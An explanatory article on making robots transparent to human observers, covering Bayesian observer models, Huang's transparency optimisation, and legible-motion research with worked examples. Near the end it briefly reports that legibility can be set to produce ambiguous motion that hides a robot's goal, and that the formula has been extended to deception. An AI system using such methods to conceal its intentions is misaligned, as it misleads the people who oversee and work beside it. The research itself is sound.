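# Choosing robot behaviour that gives a human observer an accurate model of the robot

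## What people infer about a robot from watching it

People who watch a robot form beliefs about what it is trying to do, what it will do next and what it is capable of. Researchers in human-robot interaction call these beliefs the person's mental model of the robot. The more accurate the mental model, the more transparent the robot is to that person. Engineers can improve a mental model with a manual or a spoken explanation. They can also choose the robot's behaviour, or the situations in which people see it, so that observers draw the right conclusions just by watching. Huang (2019) developed a general form of this approach in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley. The method is to predict what a person will conclude from each thing the robot might do, then pick the behaviour that leads to the most accurate conclusion.

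*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn while another car is in the way. Its planner rates speeding up to merge in front as unsafe, so the car brakes suddenly and merges behind. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety far above efficiency expects the braking, but one who doesn't may be surprised, and possibly frightened.

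A passenger who spends an hour in a self-driving car on an empty motorway will not learn how it merges in traffic. The car's planner tries to maximise a reward function, which is a weighted sum of features. Suppose that only two features count, seconds lost and cutting in close on another car. A cautious car has a weight of −1 for each second lost and −5 for cutting in, while a pushy car has −1 and −2. Merging behind another car loses three seconds, and merging in front loses none but cuts in close. The cautious car scores −3 for merging behind and −5 for merging in front, so it merges behind. The pushy car scores −3 and −2, so it merges in front. On an empty road, neither car loses time or cuts in on anyone. Both keep to their lane at the speed limit, so the passenger cannot tell which reward function the car has.

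### Over-trust, needless intervention and slow learning

A wrong mental model can lead to two opposite mistakes. Huang illustrates both with a safety driver, the person who sits in an autonomous car to take control if it fails. The driver may not take over in a dangerous situation because they wrongly expect the car to handle it well. Or the driver may panic and grab the wheel when the car does something unexpected but safe. A campaign to make people trust the car more would reduce the second mistake but increase the first. The driver needs appropriate trust, which means relying on the car where it acts correctly and taking over where it does not.

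People usually come to understand a robot through passive familiarisation, in which their mental model gradually improves as they meet the robot in whatever situations happen to come up. Huang suggests that a passenger might need hours or even days of riding to get an intuitive sense of how a car drives and what it can handle. This estimate is plausible, but it was not measured. Familiarisation is slow because most driving, such as on a motorway, is uneventful and looks much the same whatever weights the car uses. Meanwhile, the person already depends on a machine they misunderstand. Engineers can avoid this problem in a factory by listing everything a robot will do in every situation, but nobody can write such a list for city traffic or a crowded hotel lobby.

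Teaching people how a robot moves can improve their predictions, but they can still make many mistakes. In 2014 Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tested how well 25 people recruited online could learn the reaching motions of HERB, a robot with two seven-jointed arms. The conditions were much easier than in ordinary life. HERB did only one kind of task, reaching for a bottle on a table, and participants were told to try to learn how it moves as they watched it reach for 13 bottle positions, ordered from simple to complex. Before and after this training, they imagined how HERB would reach in a given situation, watched three candidate motions and picked the one that matched their expectation. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, where random choice would give 33%.

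One explanation is that the participants saw many examples but too little contrast. *Variation theory*, a theory of classroom learning, holds that people learn the limits of a concept only when they also see cases outside it. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) applies this to robots and interprets the HERB training as partly a form of repetition, the first step in the theory's sequence. The next step requires counter-examples of robot behaviour, which are rare in practice. The passenger on the motorway also has many hours of evidence, but hardly any of it distinguishes a cautious car from a pushy one.

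In a further experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, familiarisation made people more comfortable working next to the robot, but many of them then stood closer to it than was safe. The researchers concluded that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, since it keeps people wary. People can feel that they understand a robot better without actually understanding it better, and a method that raises only that feeling makes over-trust worse.

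### States, rewards and beliefs

To choose behaviour for its effect on an observer, a robot needs a mathematical description of its own situation and another of the observer's beliefs. Huang's smallest example, a robot on a grid of squares, illustrates the first. The state is the robot's position, and the actions are to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put. A trajectory is the sequence of squares the robot passes through, and may also include the actions it takes. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state, or a probability for each action.

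These pieces fit into a standard framework called a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five moves from now is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. An optimal policy yields the most discounted reward on average.

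In Huang's grid, the robot can finish on a dark-blue square worth 10 or a light-blue square worth 1, and every grey square it enters subtracts 10. Let θ be the parameters that describe a robot, here its reward weights, and θ* their true value, here (10, 1, −10). If an onlooker doesn't know which blue square is worth more or whether grey squares carry a penalty, there are four candidates for θ. With the same robot, grid and rewards, what the onlooker learns depends on where the robot starts. If it starts next to the dark-blue square, it steps onto it, and the onlooker learns nothing about grey. If it starts next to the light-blue square, it passes up that reward and walks around the grey squares to reach the dark-blue one. Only the true candidate explains both choices.

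The onlooker's mental model can now be written as a belief b(θ), the probability that the person gives to each candidate θ. Bayes' rule says how the belief should change after the person sees a trajectory ξ:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(ξ | θ)

The observer multiplies the old probability of each candidate by the probability that such a robot would have behaved this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the merging example, a passenger starts out undecided, with probability 0.5 on "cautious" and 0.5 on "pushy". The passenger thinks that a cautious car would brake in this situation 90% of the time and a pushy one 20% of the time. When the car brakes, the products are 0.45 and 0.10, and rescaling gives 0.82 for cautious. If the car brakes again in a similar situation, the probability of cautious rises to 0.95. On the empty road, both kinds of car would almost certainly do what the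 passenger sees, so both probabilities are multiplied by nearly the same number and the belief stays at 0.5, even after a hundred minutes.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Normally a human demonstrates a task and a machine infers what the human was trying to achieve. Huang, Held and colleagues swap the roles, so the robot acts and the human infers. The passenger does not need to be able to state the weights, since an implicit sense of how the car trades safety against time is enough to anticipate what it will do. But people are less exact learners than machines, because they do not perceive the precise state of the world and may not be able to tell a perfect trajectory from a slightly worse one. The robot therefore needs an observer model, an assumption about how a real person gets from b to b′, and the accuracy of that assumption limits how well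 the robot can choose its behaviour.

### Evidence that people reason this way

The main psychological support comes from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They propose that observers assume agents take roughly efficient routes to their goals, and use this assumption to infer an agent's goal from its actions. In the mathematical version, the probability that an agent takes an action rises exponentially with that action's value for reaching the goal. A parameter β sets how strictly the agent keeps to the best action, with a low β describing an erratic agent. Bayes' rule then turns these action probabilities into probabilities for each goal.

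In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through simple mazes, 17 squares wide and nine high, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. A wall blocked the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. The experimenters told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the average ratings across 99 animations with the output of four models. The best model assumed that an agent pursues a goal but occasionally switches to another, and its predictions correlated with the participants' ratings at r = 0.97. The correlation was 0.82 for a model with a single fixed goal and 0.93 for one that allowed for a stop along the way.

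The figure of 0.97 on its own is little evidence for inverse planning, because a simple rule that guesses the goal the dot last moved towards reached 0.96. The rule and full inference give the same answer on most of the animations. The evidence for inverse planning comes from a small group of trials in which their answers differ. In these trials the wall had a gap, the dot had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, and its latest moves were equally consistent with A and B. The last-move rule rated the two goals about equally likely, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, evidently because a dot bound for B would have gone through the gap.

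This is a small example of the empty-road problem. The detour was evidence about A versus B only when the wall had a gap the agent could have used as a shortcut, because without one any agent would have had to take the detour. People in the experiment took into account what the agent could have done but didn't, and a robot that teaches by example relies on observers doing this.

It is unclear how far this result applies to robots. The sixteen participants judged dots, with the possible goals labelled, and were told that each dot had one, whereas a passenger in a car gets no such list. Huang also acknowledges that the Bayesian account had been shown to work for goals, while her driving work needs people to infer the weights that determine how a car makes trade-offs, which can differ between two cars going to the same address. The success of the goal-switching model suggests another difficulty.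 When a dot abruptly turned towards B, participants quickly changed their answer to B, which the model explained as a change of goal. Huang's framework treats θ* as fixed, but an observer who sees a robot do something odd may decide that its goal has changed and not revise their view of its earlier behaviour.

Other research suggests that the habit of reading behaviour as efficient pursuit of a goal is deep-rooted and starts early. Liu and Spelke (2016) report that by the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires to other people by assuming that those people planned their actions to get the greatest benefit at the least cost. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews experiments in which adults, children and infants all consider both an agent's goals and the costs of its actions. Dragan and Srinivasa cite earlier work in which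 people also expected robots to act efficiently.

The inverse-planning account holds that observers assume an agent plans efficiently. Ho and Griffiths say the assumption of human rationality is false, and half a century of research on biased decisions supports them, but observers may assume more rationality than they themselves possess. A robot that runs an optimiser also fits the assumption better than a person does. A more serious limit of the account is that people explain behaviour by much else besides goals and costs. Ho and Griffiths list emotions, habits and social norms among the things that observers attribute to others. A passenger may think the car braked suddenly because it was nervous or faulty, and a robot whose observer model contains only reward weights cannot anticipate either conclusion.

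### From legible motion to transparency

Predictability is how well a robot's motion matches what an observer expects when they already know the goal. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the goal from part of the motion. Transparency is how close the observer's belief is to the true robot model, which may describe a goal, reward weights, a policy or a physical limit.

The concepts of legibility and predictability come from work at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) defined predictability as inference from goal to motion and legibility as inference from motion to goal, and found in experiments that the two can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had a robot deliberately depart from the expected path to show its goal sooner. The robot planned its motion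 around what a person would conclude from it, but it could convey only its goal.

The other source is algorithmic teaching, in which a teacher who knows how a learner learns computes the best examples to show that learner. Researchers had used it to teach reward functions to machines running inverse reinforcement learning, and to teach people to classify images. Huang, Held and colleagues combined the two lines of research in 2017, using a simulated car to teach people its driving style. The car always drove optimally under its own reward function, and the method chose which situations people saw, such as a merge with another car in the lane. Huang's 2019 thesis extended the approach to learned policies and to the physical limits that make a robot fail at a task.

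## Transparency as an optimisation problem

Huang treats communicating a robot's goals, driving style, learned policy and physical limits as a single planning problem. Like the robot's ordinary task, this problem is a Markov decision process, but it has different states, actions and rewards.

### A state that includes the observer's belief

Each state is a pair, [s, b]. The first part, s, is the physical state, such as the robot's square on a grid or the positions of the cars on a road. The second part is the observer's belief b(θ).

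The planner needs both the physical state and the observer's belief. The physical state determines what the robot can do next and how much that will reveal. The belief matters because the same behaviour affects people differently depending on what they already think. In the merging example, the first sudden braking changed the passenger's belief much more than an identical second one.

An action in this process is a behaviour ξ, either a single movement or a whole trajectory. Huang's definition also allows speech and pictures, but she concentrates on motion because people draw conclusions from how a robot moves, even when no one intends them to.

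After the action, the physical state changes as in any planning problem, and the onlooker's belief changes by Bayes' rule. The likelihood P(ξ | θ) in that rule is the onlooker's estimate of how probable the behaviour ξ would be if the robot were of type θ, and it may differ from the real probability.

When roboticists plan with beliefs, the beliefs are usually the robot's own. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a robot that is unsure of its surroundings keeps track of the possibilities and acts partly to find out more. In the transparency problem, the robot already knows θ*, and the observer is uncertain about it. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, stress this difference in a closely related framework, which Miura and Zilberstein introduced in 2021. One consequence is that the best achievable score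 can jump when the belief changes only slightly, which does not happen in an ordinary POMDP. The version by Lepers et al. also covers an observer who sees only part of what happens, so a robot with a choice of routes may have a reason to take the one where people can see it.

The robot cannot observe b either. It assumes a starting belief and calculates every later one from the observer model. The belief part of the state is therefore an estimate, and the basic process does not correct it if it diverges from what the person thinks.

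### Scoring a change of belief

The reward measures how much closer the belief has moved to the truth. Huang measures the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a true distribution p and a belief q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(θ) × log [p(θ) / q(θ)]

where the sum runs over all candidates and log is the natural logarithm. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains this in terms of surprise. Seeing something you had given probability q surprises you by −log q, and the divergence is the average extra surprise of a person who believes q when the truth is p.

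The true distribution gives probability 1 to θ* and 0 to everything else, so every term but one vanishes and the divergence is −log b(θ*). It is 0.69 when the onlooker gives the truth a probability of 0.5, about 0.05 at 0.95, and zero at certainty. The order of p and q matters because swapping them would make the divergence infinite whenever the onlooker gave any probability to a wrong candidate, and the robot could not use it to tell a good belief from a bad one.

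The reward for an example is the amount by which it reduces the divergence:

R = log b′(θ*) − log b(θ*)

Suppose the robot shows n examples. Let b₁ be the belief before the first and bₙ₊₁ the belief after the last. Huang sets the discount factor of this process to 1, so the total reward is a plain sum:

[log b₂(θ*) − log b₁(θ*)] + [log b₃(θ*) − log b₂(θ*)] + … + [log bₙ₊₁(θ*) − log bₙ(θ*)]

Each intermediate belief appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave log bₙ₊₁(θ*) − log b₁(θ*). In the merging example, where the probability of "cautious" went from 0.5 to 0.82 and then to 0.95, the first braking adds 0.49 and the second adds 0.15. The total is 0.64, which equals log(0.95/0.5).

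The robot cannot change the belief that the onlooker starts with. To maximise the total, it only has to choose the examples that make the final probability of θ* as high as possible:

choose ξ₁, …, ξₙ to maximise P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ)

The number of possible sets grows quickly with n, and a planner can save work by picking examples one at a time.

*The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) derives the same quantity from a more general definition. It defines transparency as a small divergence between the model that drives an agent and the model an observer uses to explain the agent. When the agent follows one definite policy, this divergence reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability the observer assigns to that policy.

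Because the intermediate beliefs cancel, the score doesn't depend on how soon the person understands, which is odd for a method meant to shorten familiarisation. A car could show five clips of an empty motorway and then two merges, or the two merges first, and the total would be the same. Speed affects the score only if the designer picks a small n, or a discount factor below 1 so that early gains count for more. Lepers and colleagues, following Miura and Zilberstein, instead penalise the robot at every step by the distance between the observer's current belief and the ideal one, so the total penalty grows the longer the observer misunderstands.

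The score also ignores how far each wrong candidate is from the true one. If a car's true penalty for cutting in is −5, a passenger who is sure it is −4.9 would predict almost every manoeuvre correctly. The score would still treat this passenger like one who is sure the car is rewarded for cutting in, because both give the true value a probability of zero. This matters less when the candidates are few and clearly different.

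The reward doesn't include the robot's ordinary job. A delivery robot that maximised this reward could spend its time driving in patterns that inform observers and never deliver anything. Designers can add a reward for the task, but the robot then has to trade transparency against efficiency.

### Four reward functions on a grid

Huang's grid is small enough to do the whole calculation by hand. There are four candidates, because either blue square may be the better one and grey squares may carry a penalty of 10 or none. If the onlooker initially gives each candidate a probability of 1/4, the divergence from the truth starts at log 4, or about 1.39. The robot can choose only its starting square, and from there it acts optimally.

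First, suppose an observer rules out every reward function for which the robot's trajectory is not optimal, then assigns equal probability to the rest. Huang calls this exact inference. If the robot starts beside the dark-blue square and steps onto it, the observer rules out both candidates in which the light-blue square is worth more. The other two remain, because a robot one step from the better square has no reason to enter a grey one, whatever the penalty. The probability of θ* rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so its log probability increases by log 2, or about 0.69.

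If the robot starts beside the light-blue square, it turns away from it and goes round the grey squares to the dark-blue one. Turning away rules out the same two candidates as before. The detour rules out the candidate in which grey squares carry no penalty, since a robot with those weights would have taken the shorter way across. Only θ* is left, and the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, which is the most any example could give from this starting belief.

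The last elimination depends on the discount factor of 0.9 in the robot's own task, which is separate from the factor of 1 in the transparency process. Discounting makes a prize at the end of a longer route worth less. Without it, a robot that could cross grey squares without penalty would score 10 by either route, so the detour would also be optimal and the onlooker could not rule out that candidate.

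### An observer who allows for mistakes

Striking out is harsh. A single step that looks slightly wasteful would eliminate a candidate for good. In her grid calculation Huang uses a softer likelihood, which rises exponentially with the reward that the trajectory earns under θ. (She describes this observer as exact too, because it sees the trajectory perfectly and computes its reward perfectly, so the thesis has one name for two different models.) Written out in full, with the same strictness parameter β as in the inverse-planning model, the likelihood is

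P(ξ | θ) = exp[β R(ξ; θ)] / Σ exp[β R(ξ′; θ)]

Here R(ξ; θ) is the total discounted reward of trajectory ξ under θ, and the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the robot could have taken. Researchers call an agent that behaves this way noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. It usually takes good options, sometimes takes worse ones, and rarely takes ones with much lower reward.

The grid example depends on the denominator. The detour never touches a grey square, so it earns the same reward whether the penalty for entering one is 10 or zero. The numerator is therefore the same for both candidates, and only the alternatives in the denominator distinguish them.

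Some made-up distances show how. Suppose that a robot beside the light-blue square has three options. It can step onto that square in one move, reach the dark-blue square in four moves by entering a grey square on the second, or go round in eight moves. With a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 1, the discounted rewards and the resulting likelihoods are:

| Candidate weights (dark blue, light blue, grey) | Step onto light blue | Cross grey | Go round | Likelihood of going round |
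|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, −10 (true) | 0.9 | −1.5 | 4.3 | 0.97 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 0.09 |
| 1, 10, −10 | 9.0 | −7.4 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| 1, 10, 0 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |

After seeing the robot go round, the observer gives the true candidate a probability of 0.91 instead of 1, and the gain is 1.29 instead of 1.39. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to the candidate in which grey squares carry no penalty, because a slightly careless robot of that type might also have gone round.

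An observer who didn't notice the shortcut would have no reason to prefer one of the first two candidates to the other, so the probability of θ* would stop at about 1/2. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out this weakness in the reverse case, where a robot interprets a human. The person's alternatives are usually implicit, and a robot that assumes the wrong set may infer the wrong reward.

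The result depends heavily on β. At β = 0, the onlooker assumes the robot acts at random and so learns nothing from watching it, and the probability of θ* stays at 1/4. With the distances above, that probability rises to 0.35 at β = 0.1 and 0.99 at β = 2. As β approaches infinity, only optimal trajectories have nonzero probability, and the formula becomes the striking-out rule.

*Human irrationality* (2021) describes Boltzmann rationality as the most popular random model of choice in reward inference, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats it as the standard. Jeon and colleagues give one justification. If all you know about an agent is how far its choices fall short of the best reward on average, the Boltzmann formula describes the most random behaviour consistent with that fact, so it adds no further assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*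 (2024) mentions a reasonable alternative, the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which a person picks the best option according to a slightly randomised version of their true values.

These arguments are about how to model a fallible person's actions, but in the transparency problem the person is the observer and the robot acts. A robot with a good optimiser may make no mistakes, and β then describes how much error the observer expects from it. We cannot derive the value of β for a real passenger from these arguments alone.

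Modellers can also apply the formula to one action at a time, as Baker and colleagues did in their maze experiments, and multiply the results along the path. They then replace the total reward with the Q-value, the reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts optimally afterwards. Huang prefers whole trajectories for driving, because the action-by-action version assigns higher probability to paths that offer few choices. A car in a tunnel with no exits has only one way to go, so each step has probability 1, while each step across a wide square has a lower probability because the car could have gone in other directions.

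### Exaggerating motion and choosing situations

A robot arm reaching for one of two bottles cannot rearrange the table, so it has to move differently to make its goal clearer. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives the example of an arm that swings further to the right than necessary to show that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle. This motion comes from the same formula as Huang's, which picks the behaviour that gives the true θ the highest probability in the observer's updated belief.

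People do something similar without being told how. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 59 online participants moved across a small grid to one of three marked goals. One group only had to get there, while the other had to show a partner where the reward was. For the two goals where routes differed in clarity, the group that was showing took the less ambiguous route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group, even though entering the goal square would have revealed the reward's location anyway.

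In a second experiment by Ho and colleagues, 58 people crossed a grid where some coloured tiles were safe and others lost them points. People who only had to do the task took efficient routes. Those who had to teach another person which colours were safe went out of their way to walk on safe coloured tiles, even when plain white ones were available, and sometimes looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Their demonstrations also helped a standard IRL algorithm, even though it does not account for the demonstrator's intent to teach.

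Designers who control the situation can instead leave the robot's behaviour unchanged and choose where people see it. In Dragan's example, people see a car with an aggressive driving style on a road where its best trajectory is to merge closely in front of another vehicle. Designers often have this kind of control in a simulator, but rarely on a real road. They could also combine the two methods by exaggerating the motion in a carefully chosen situation, but in her work on reward functions and policies, Huang assumes for simplicity that the robot always acts optimally.

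That assumption has an advantage she does not discuss at length. A passenger who sees the car's optimal behaviour in a chosen situation sees what the car would really do there, so simply remembering the example is useful. By contrast, the arm exaggerates its reach for the observer's benefit, and a person who took that for its normal motion would predict the next reach badly.

Exaggeration also fits the observer model poorly. In that model, the onlooker assumes that the robot is only pursuing its goal, but the robot is also altering its motion to influence the onlooker. Lepers and colleagues note that such an agent's behaviour will probably not match any of the observer's candidates perfectly. An observer who eliminates candidates that don't match would have to reject the true one as soon as the robot exaggerated, so the method only makes sense with an observer who tolerates imperfect matches,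 such as the Boltzmann observer.

No choice of situation will let an observer who rules out candidates distinguish between some sets of weights. For example, a car with weights of −2 for each second lost and −10 for cutting in always makes the same choices as one with −1 and −5, because only the ratio matters. This ambiguity is harmless if the passenger only needs to predict the car, and a designer can remove it by fixing the scale of the weights in advance.

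### What changes between applications

Huang uses the same maximisation for goals, reward functions, policies and physical limits. The meaning of θ changes, and so do the examples and the likelihood:

| What the robot communicates | θ | Example | Likelihood of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which goal the robot is heading for | All or part of a motion | Rises exponentially with the motion's reward for that goal |
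| Reward function | The weights on the reward features | The optimal trajectory in a chosen situation | Rises exponentially with the trajectory's total reward, or, in exact inference, 1 if the trajectory is optimal and 0 if not |
| Policy | The parameters of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network | States paired with the actions the policy takes in them | The product of the probabilities that the policy gives to those actions |
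| Physical limits | The reward weights together with the limits on movement | A trajectory in which the robot attempts the task | At each step, how good the action is under the reward, times the probability of the resulting movement under the limits |

The scheme is hardest to apply when the observer has to learn the robot's policy. If the policy is a large neural network, an observer who sees its action in one state learns almost nothing about its actions in others, so no small set of examples could identify θ*. Huang therefore shows people only the critical states, in which a few actions are much better than the rest, and tells them that the policy does not strongly favour any action in other states.

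Physical limits pose a different problem because an observer can usually see where a robot is but not how hard it is pushing. A robot that has grasped a heavy object and stopped could be straining or resting. The observer model therefore has to add up the probabilities of all the actions that could have produced what the observer saw.

### What the designers have to get right

The calculation depends on the observer updating their beliefs as the model predicts. Persiani and Hellström acknowledge that an agent generally cannot know which model a person is using to explain its behaviour. They therefore give the imagined observer a version of the agent's own model, with the same variables but different probabilities. This makes the two models easy to compare, but it assumes that a passenger thinks about driving in the same terms as the car's planner.

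The observer also has to consider θ* possible. Bayes' rule multiplies old probabilities, so a candidate that starts with zero probability stays there however many examples the observer sees. A passenger who thinks cars trade off only time and safety has no candidate for a car that also tries to save fuel. Even when the features are right, the weights can take infinitely many values. In her driving work, Huang replaces them with a random sample of candidates so that the sum in Bayes' rule can be computed.

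The robot's designers must also know θ*. If they wrote the reward weights by hand, they can look them up. If the policy was learned, they can read every parameter of the network and still not know what trade-offs it makes, or whether it makes them consistently. Huang therefore restricts the teaching of reward functions to robots that perfectly optimise one, because only those robots make the same trade-offs in every situation. If the designers are wrong about θ*, the planner will pick the examples that best support their mistaken description, and the passenger may confidently believe it.

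## Motion that reveals the robot's goal

A robot's goal is the easiest part of its model to convey, because the robot knows its goal and a person can usually see the candidates. The difficulty is conveying it early enough. Someone clearing a table beside a robot arm needs to know which of the last two glasses the arm is reaching for in time to pick up the other one. Every motion that ends at the right glass eventually reveals the goal, so the robot needs a score that rewards revealing it early. In some tasks a robot also has to show what it believes a user's goal to be, but the basic problem concerns the robot's own goal.

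### Inferring a goal from an unfinished movement

Dragan and colleagues proposed the standard model of this inference in 2013. An observer has seen the robot travel from its start S to a point Q and asks how sensible that path would be as a way of reaching each goal. Let C(S→Q) be the cost of the path so far, V_G(Q) the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to goal G, and V_G(S) the lowest cost of getting there from the start. Then

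P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp[−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)] / exp[−V_G(S)]

The fraction compares the most efficient trip to G that includes the observed path with the most efficient trip to G overall. It equals 1 if the robot has taken no detour so far, and it shrinks as the detour grows. Bayes' rule then combines it with the prior probability of G and rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals sum to 1. This is the same Boltzmann observer, except that the trajectory is unfinished and the observer assumes that the robot will complete it efficiently.

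The legibility score is a weighted average, over the whole movement, of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G*:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger at the beginning of the movement. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the movement's duration, which falls steadily to zero. A rough version takes a weighted average of the observer's belief in the true goal at three moments, with weights 3, 2 and 1. An arm that brings this belief to 0.5, 0.6 and then 1.0 scores 0.62, while one that brings it to 0.8, 0.9 and then 1.0 scores 0.87. Huang's undiscounted total would rate the two arms equally, because both leave the observer certain at the end.

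The predictability score of a motion towards a known goal, exp(−C), depends only on the motion's cost C. The score falls as the cost rises, so the most predictable motion is the one with the lowest cost. Comparing this score with the legibility score shows how much legibility a robot gains for the predictability it gives up.

### Leaning out too far

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and could be heading for a goal on the left at (−3, 4) or on the right at (3, 4). The cost function is path length, and the observer initially thinks the two goals are equally likely. The true goal is the left one. Where should the robot be after travelling 2.5 units in a straight line?

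| Position after 2.5 units | Distance left to the left goal | Distance left to the right goal | Probability of the left goal | Length of the whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, 2), straight at the goal | 2.50 | 4.92 | 0.92 | 5.00 |
| (−2, 1.5), leaning out | 2.69 | 5.59 | 0.95 | 5.19 (4% longer) |
| (−2.5, 0), sideways | 4.03 | 6.80 | 0.94 | 6.53 (31% longer) |

Both goals are 5 units from the start, and the robot has travelled 2.5 units whichever goal it is heading for, so these terms cancel and only the difference between the two remaining distances matters. On the straight path the difference is 2.42, which gives the left goal a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2.42), or 0.92. Leaning out widens the difference to 2.90. Going sideways takes the robot further from the right goal but also leaves it far from the left one, so the difference falls to 2.77. No position 2.5 units from the start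 gives the left goal a probability above about 0.953. Past a certain point, more exaggeration makes the route much longer and the goal slightly less clear.

This result depends on measuring cost by path length. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa add up squared speeds instead. This cost is common in motion planning because it produces smooth trajectories and makes V_G easy to calculate. If the robot takes the same time to reach each of the three positions, the evidence for the left goal then depends only on how far left the robot is, so the sideways position becomes the clearest. The robot could keep raising its score by swinging ever further left. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that optimising the score can make a motion arbitrarily unpredictable.

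The trouble comes from rescaling the two goals' probabilities so that they add up to 1. Any effort the robot has wasted counts equally against both goals and cancels out. So this imagined observer can never decide, as a real observer can, that the robot has broken down or is going somewhere else.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the optimiser to motions whose total cost stays within a fixed maximum. The optimiser starts from the most predictable motion, stored as a list of points along the path. At each step it calculates how a small shift of each point would change the legibility score, moves the points to raise the score, and spreads each shift along the rest of the path to keep the motion smooth. If a step would exceed the maximum cost, the optimiser removes the part that adds cost and keeps the rest. They call the permitted set of motions a trust region, because the observer model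 is trustworthy only for motions that are not too strange. In the worked example, a maximum length of 5.2 would allow the robot to lean out but not to go sideways.

The limit doesn't solve the problem of choosing the cost function. If people expect an arm to move in a way that doesn't minimise that function, the optimiser starts from the wrong motion and misjudges how strange other motions will look to them. Dragan and Srinivasa call this a main remaining challenge, and suggest that a robot might learn what each user expects or train the user to expect its own way of moving.

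### How much exaggeration people can follow

To find a good limit, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 320 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and obtained 297 usable responses. Each participant watched one slow, 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and stopped it as soon as they felt confident which goal the dot was heading for. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. The researchers compared seven motions: the straight path and six paths optimised under cost limits that doubled from 10 to 320.

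Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight one, and the average score was highest at 40. The researchers had expected scores to fall beyond some point, but the scores only stopped rising. This may be because the measure was based on when people chose to answer. With the limit at 320, most people either stopped the video near the start to guess the goal or waited until the end, so the measure could not show whether the middle of the motion confused them.

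A second experiment therefore had all 90 participants answer at the same point. After seeing the first half of the motion, they named the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They were more accurate and more confident with a limit of 40 than with the straight path or a limit of 320. With the most exaggerated motion, they were also more likely to believe that the robot was heading for neither goal, a possibility the formula leaves out.

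The value of 40 applies only to that scene and that cost function, so the designers of another robot would have to find their own limit by testing it on people. A dot moving between two marked goals is also an easy case, though Dragan and Srinivasa report that in earlier experiments, motions with higher legibility scores were easier to read for both a dot and a reaching robot. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that algorithms of this kind assume an all-seeing observer. A real person watches from one place and may barely see the arm lean if it leans directly towards or away from them.

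Videos can show that people infer a robot's goal sooner, but not whether this helps them work with the robot. Dragan and other researchers tested that in 2015 in a physical collaboration. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) says that people in this task had to act on the goal they predicted for the robot. Legible motion made the robot easier to interpret and the interaction more fluent, and participants felt more strongly that they were collaborating. They preferred it to both the most efficient motion and motion planned only to avoid obstacles. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), concludes that predictability and legibility both improve task performance and raise trust and comfort. The gain in performance is stronger evidence of understanding, since trust can rise without it.

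A robot can also learn legible motion without a formula for what people infer. Busch, Grizou and colleagues trained a robot this way in 2017 by rewarding it when it and a person completed a joint task quickly and successfully. Grizou explains that the sooner the person recognises the robot's intention, the sooner they can start their own part, so rewarding speed indirectly favours legible motion. The robot learns from people's actual reactions rather than a model of an observer, but it needs people to practise with.

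### Adjustable motion and legible plans

Always producing the most legible motion is inconvenient when the robot needs to move quickly or nobody is watching. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) instead makes legibility adjustable on a scale from −1, the most ambiguous motion, to 1, the most legible. Motion near −1 hides the robot's goal, and Dragan's thesis had already extended the legibility formula to deception.

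Their method gives every point in space a score, called its "information potential". It treats the robot's position as a noisy clue to its goal, assuming that a robot heading for a goal is more likely to be close to it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the true goal from the robot's position, and the information potential is the negative logarithm of that probability. This is the same quantity as Huang's divergence, calculated from the position alone. A trajectory's score is the total potential along it, with more weight on early points, and a low total means the motion is legible.

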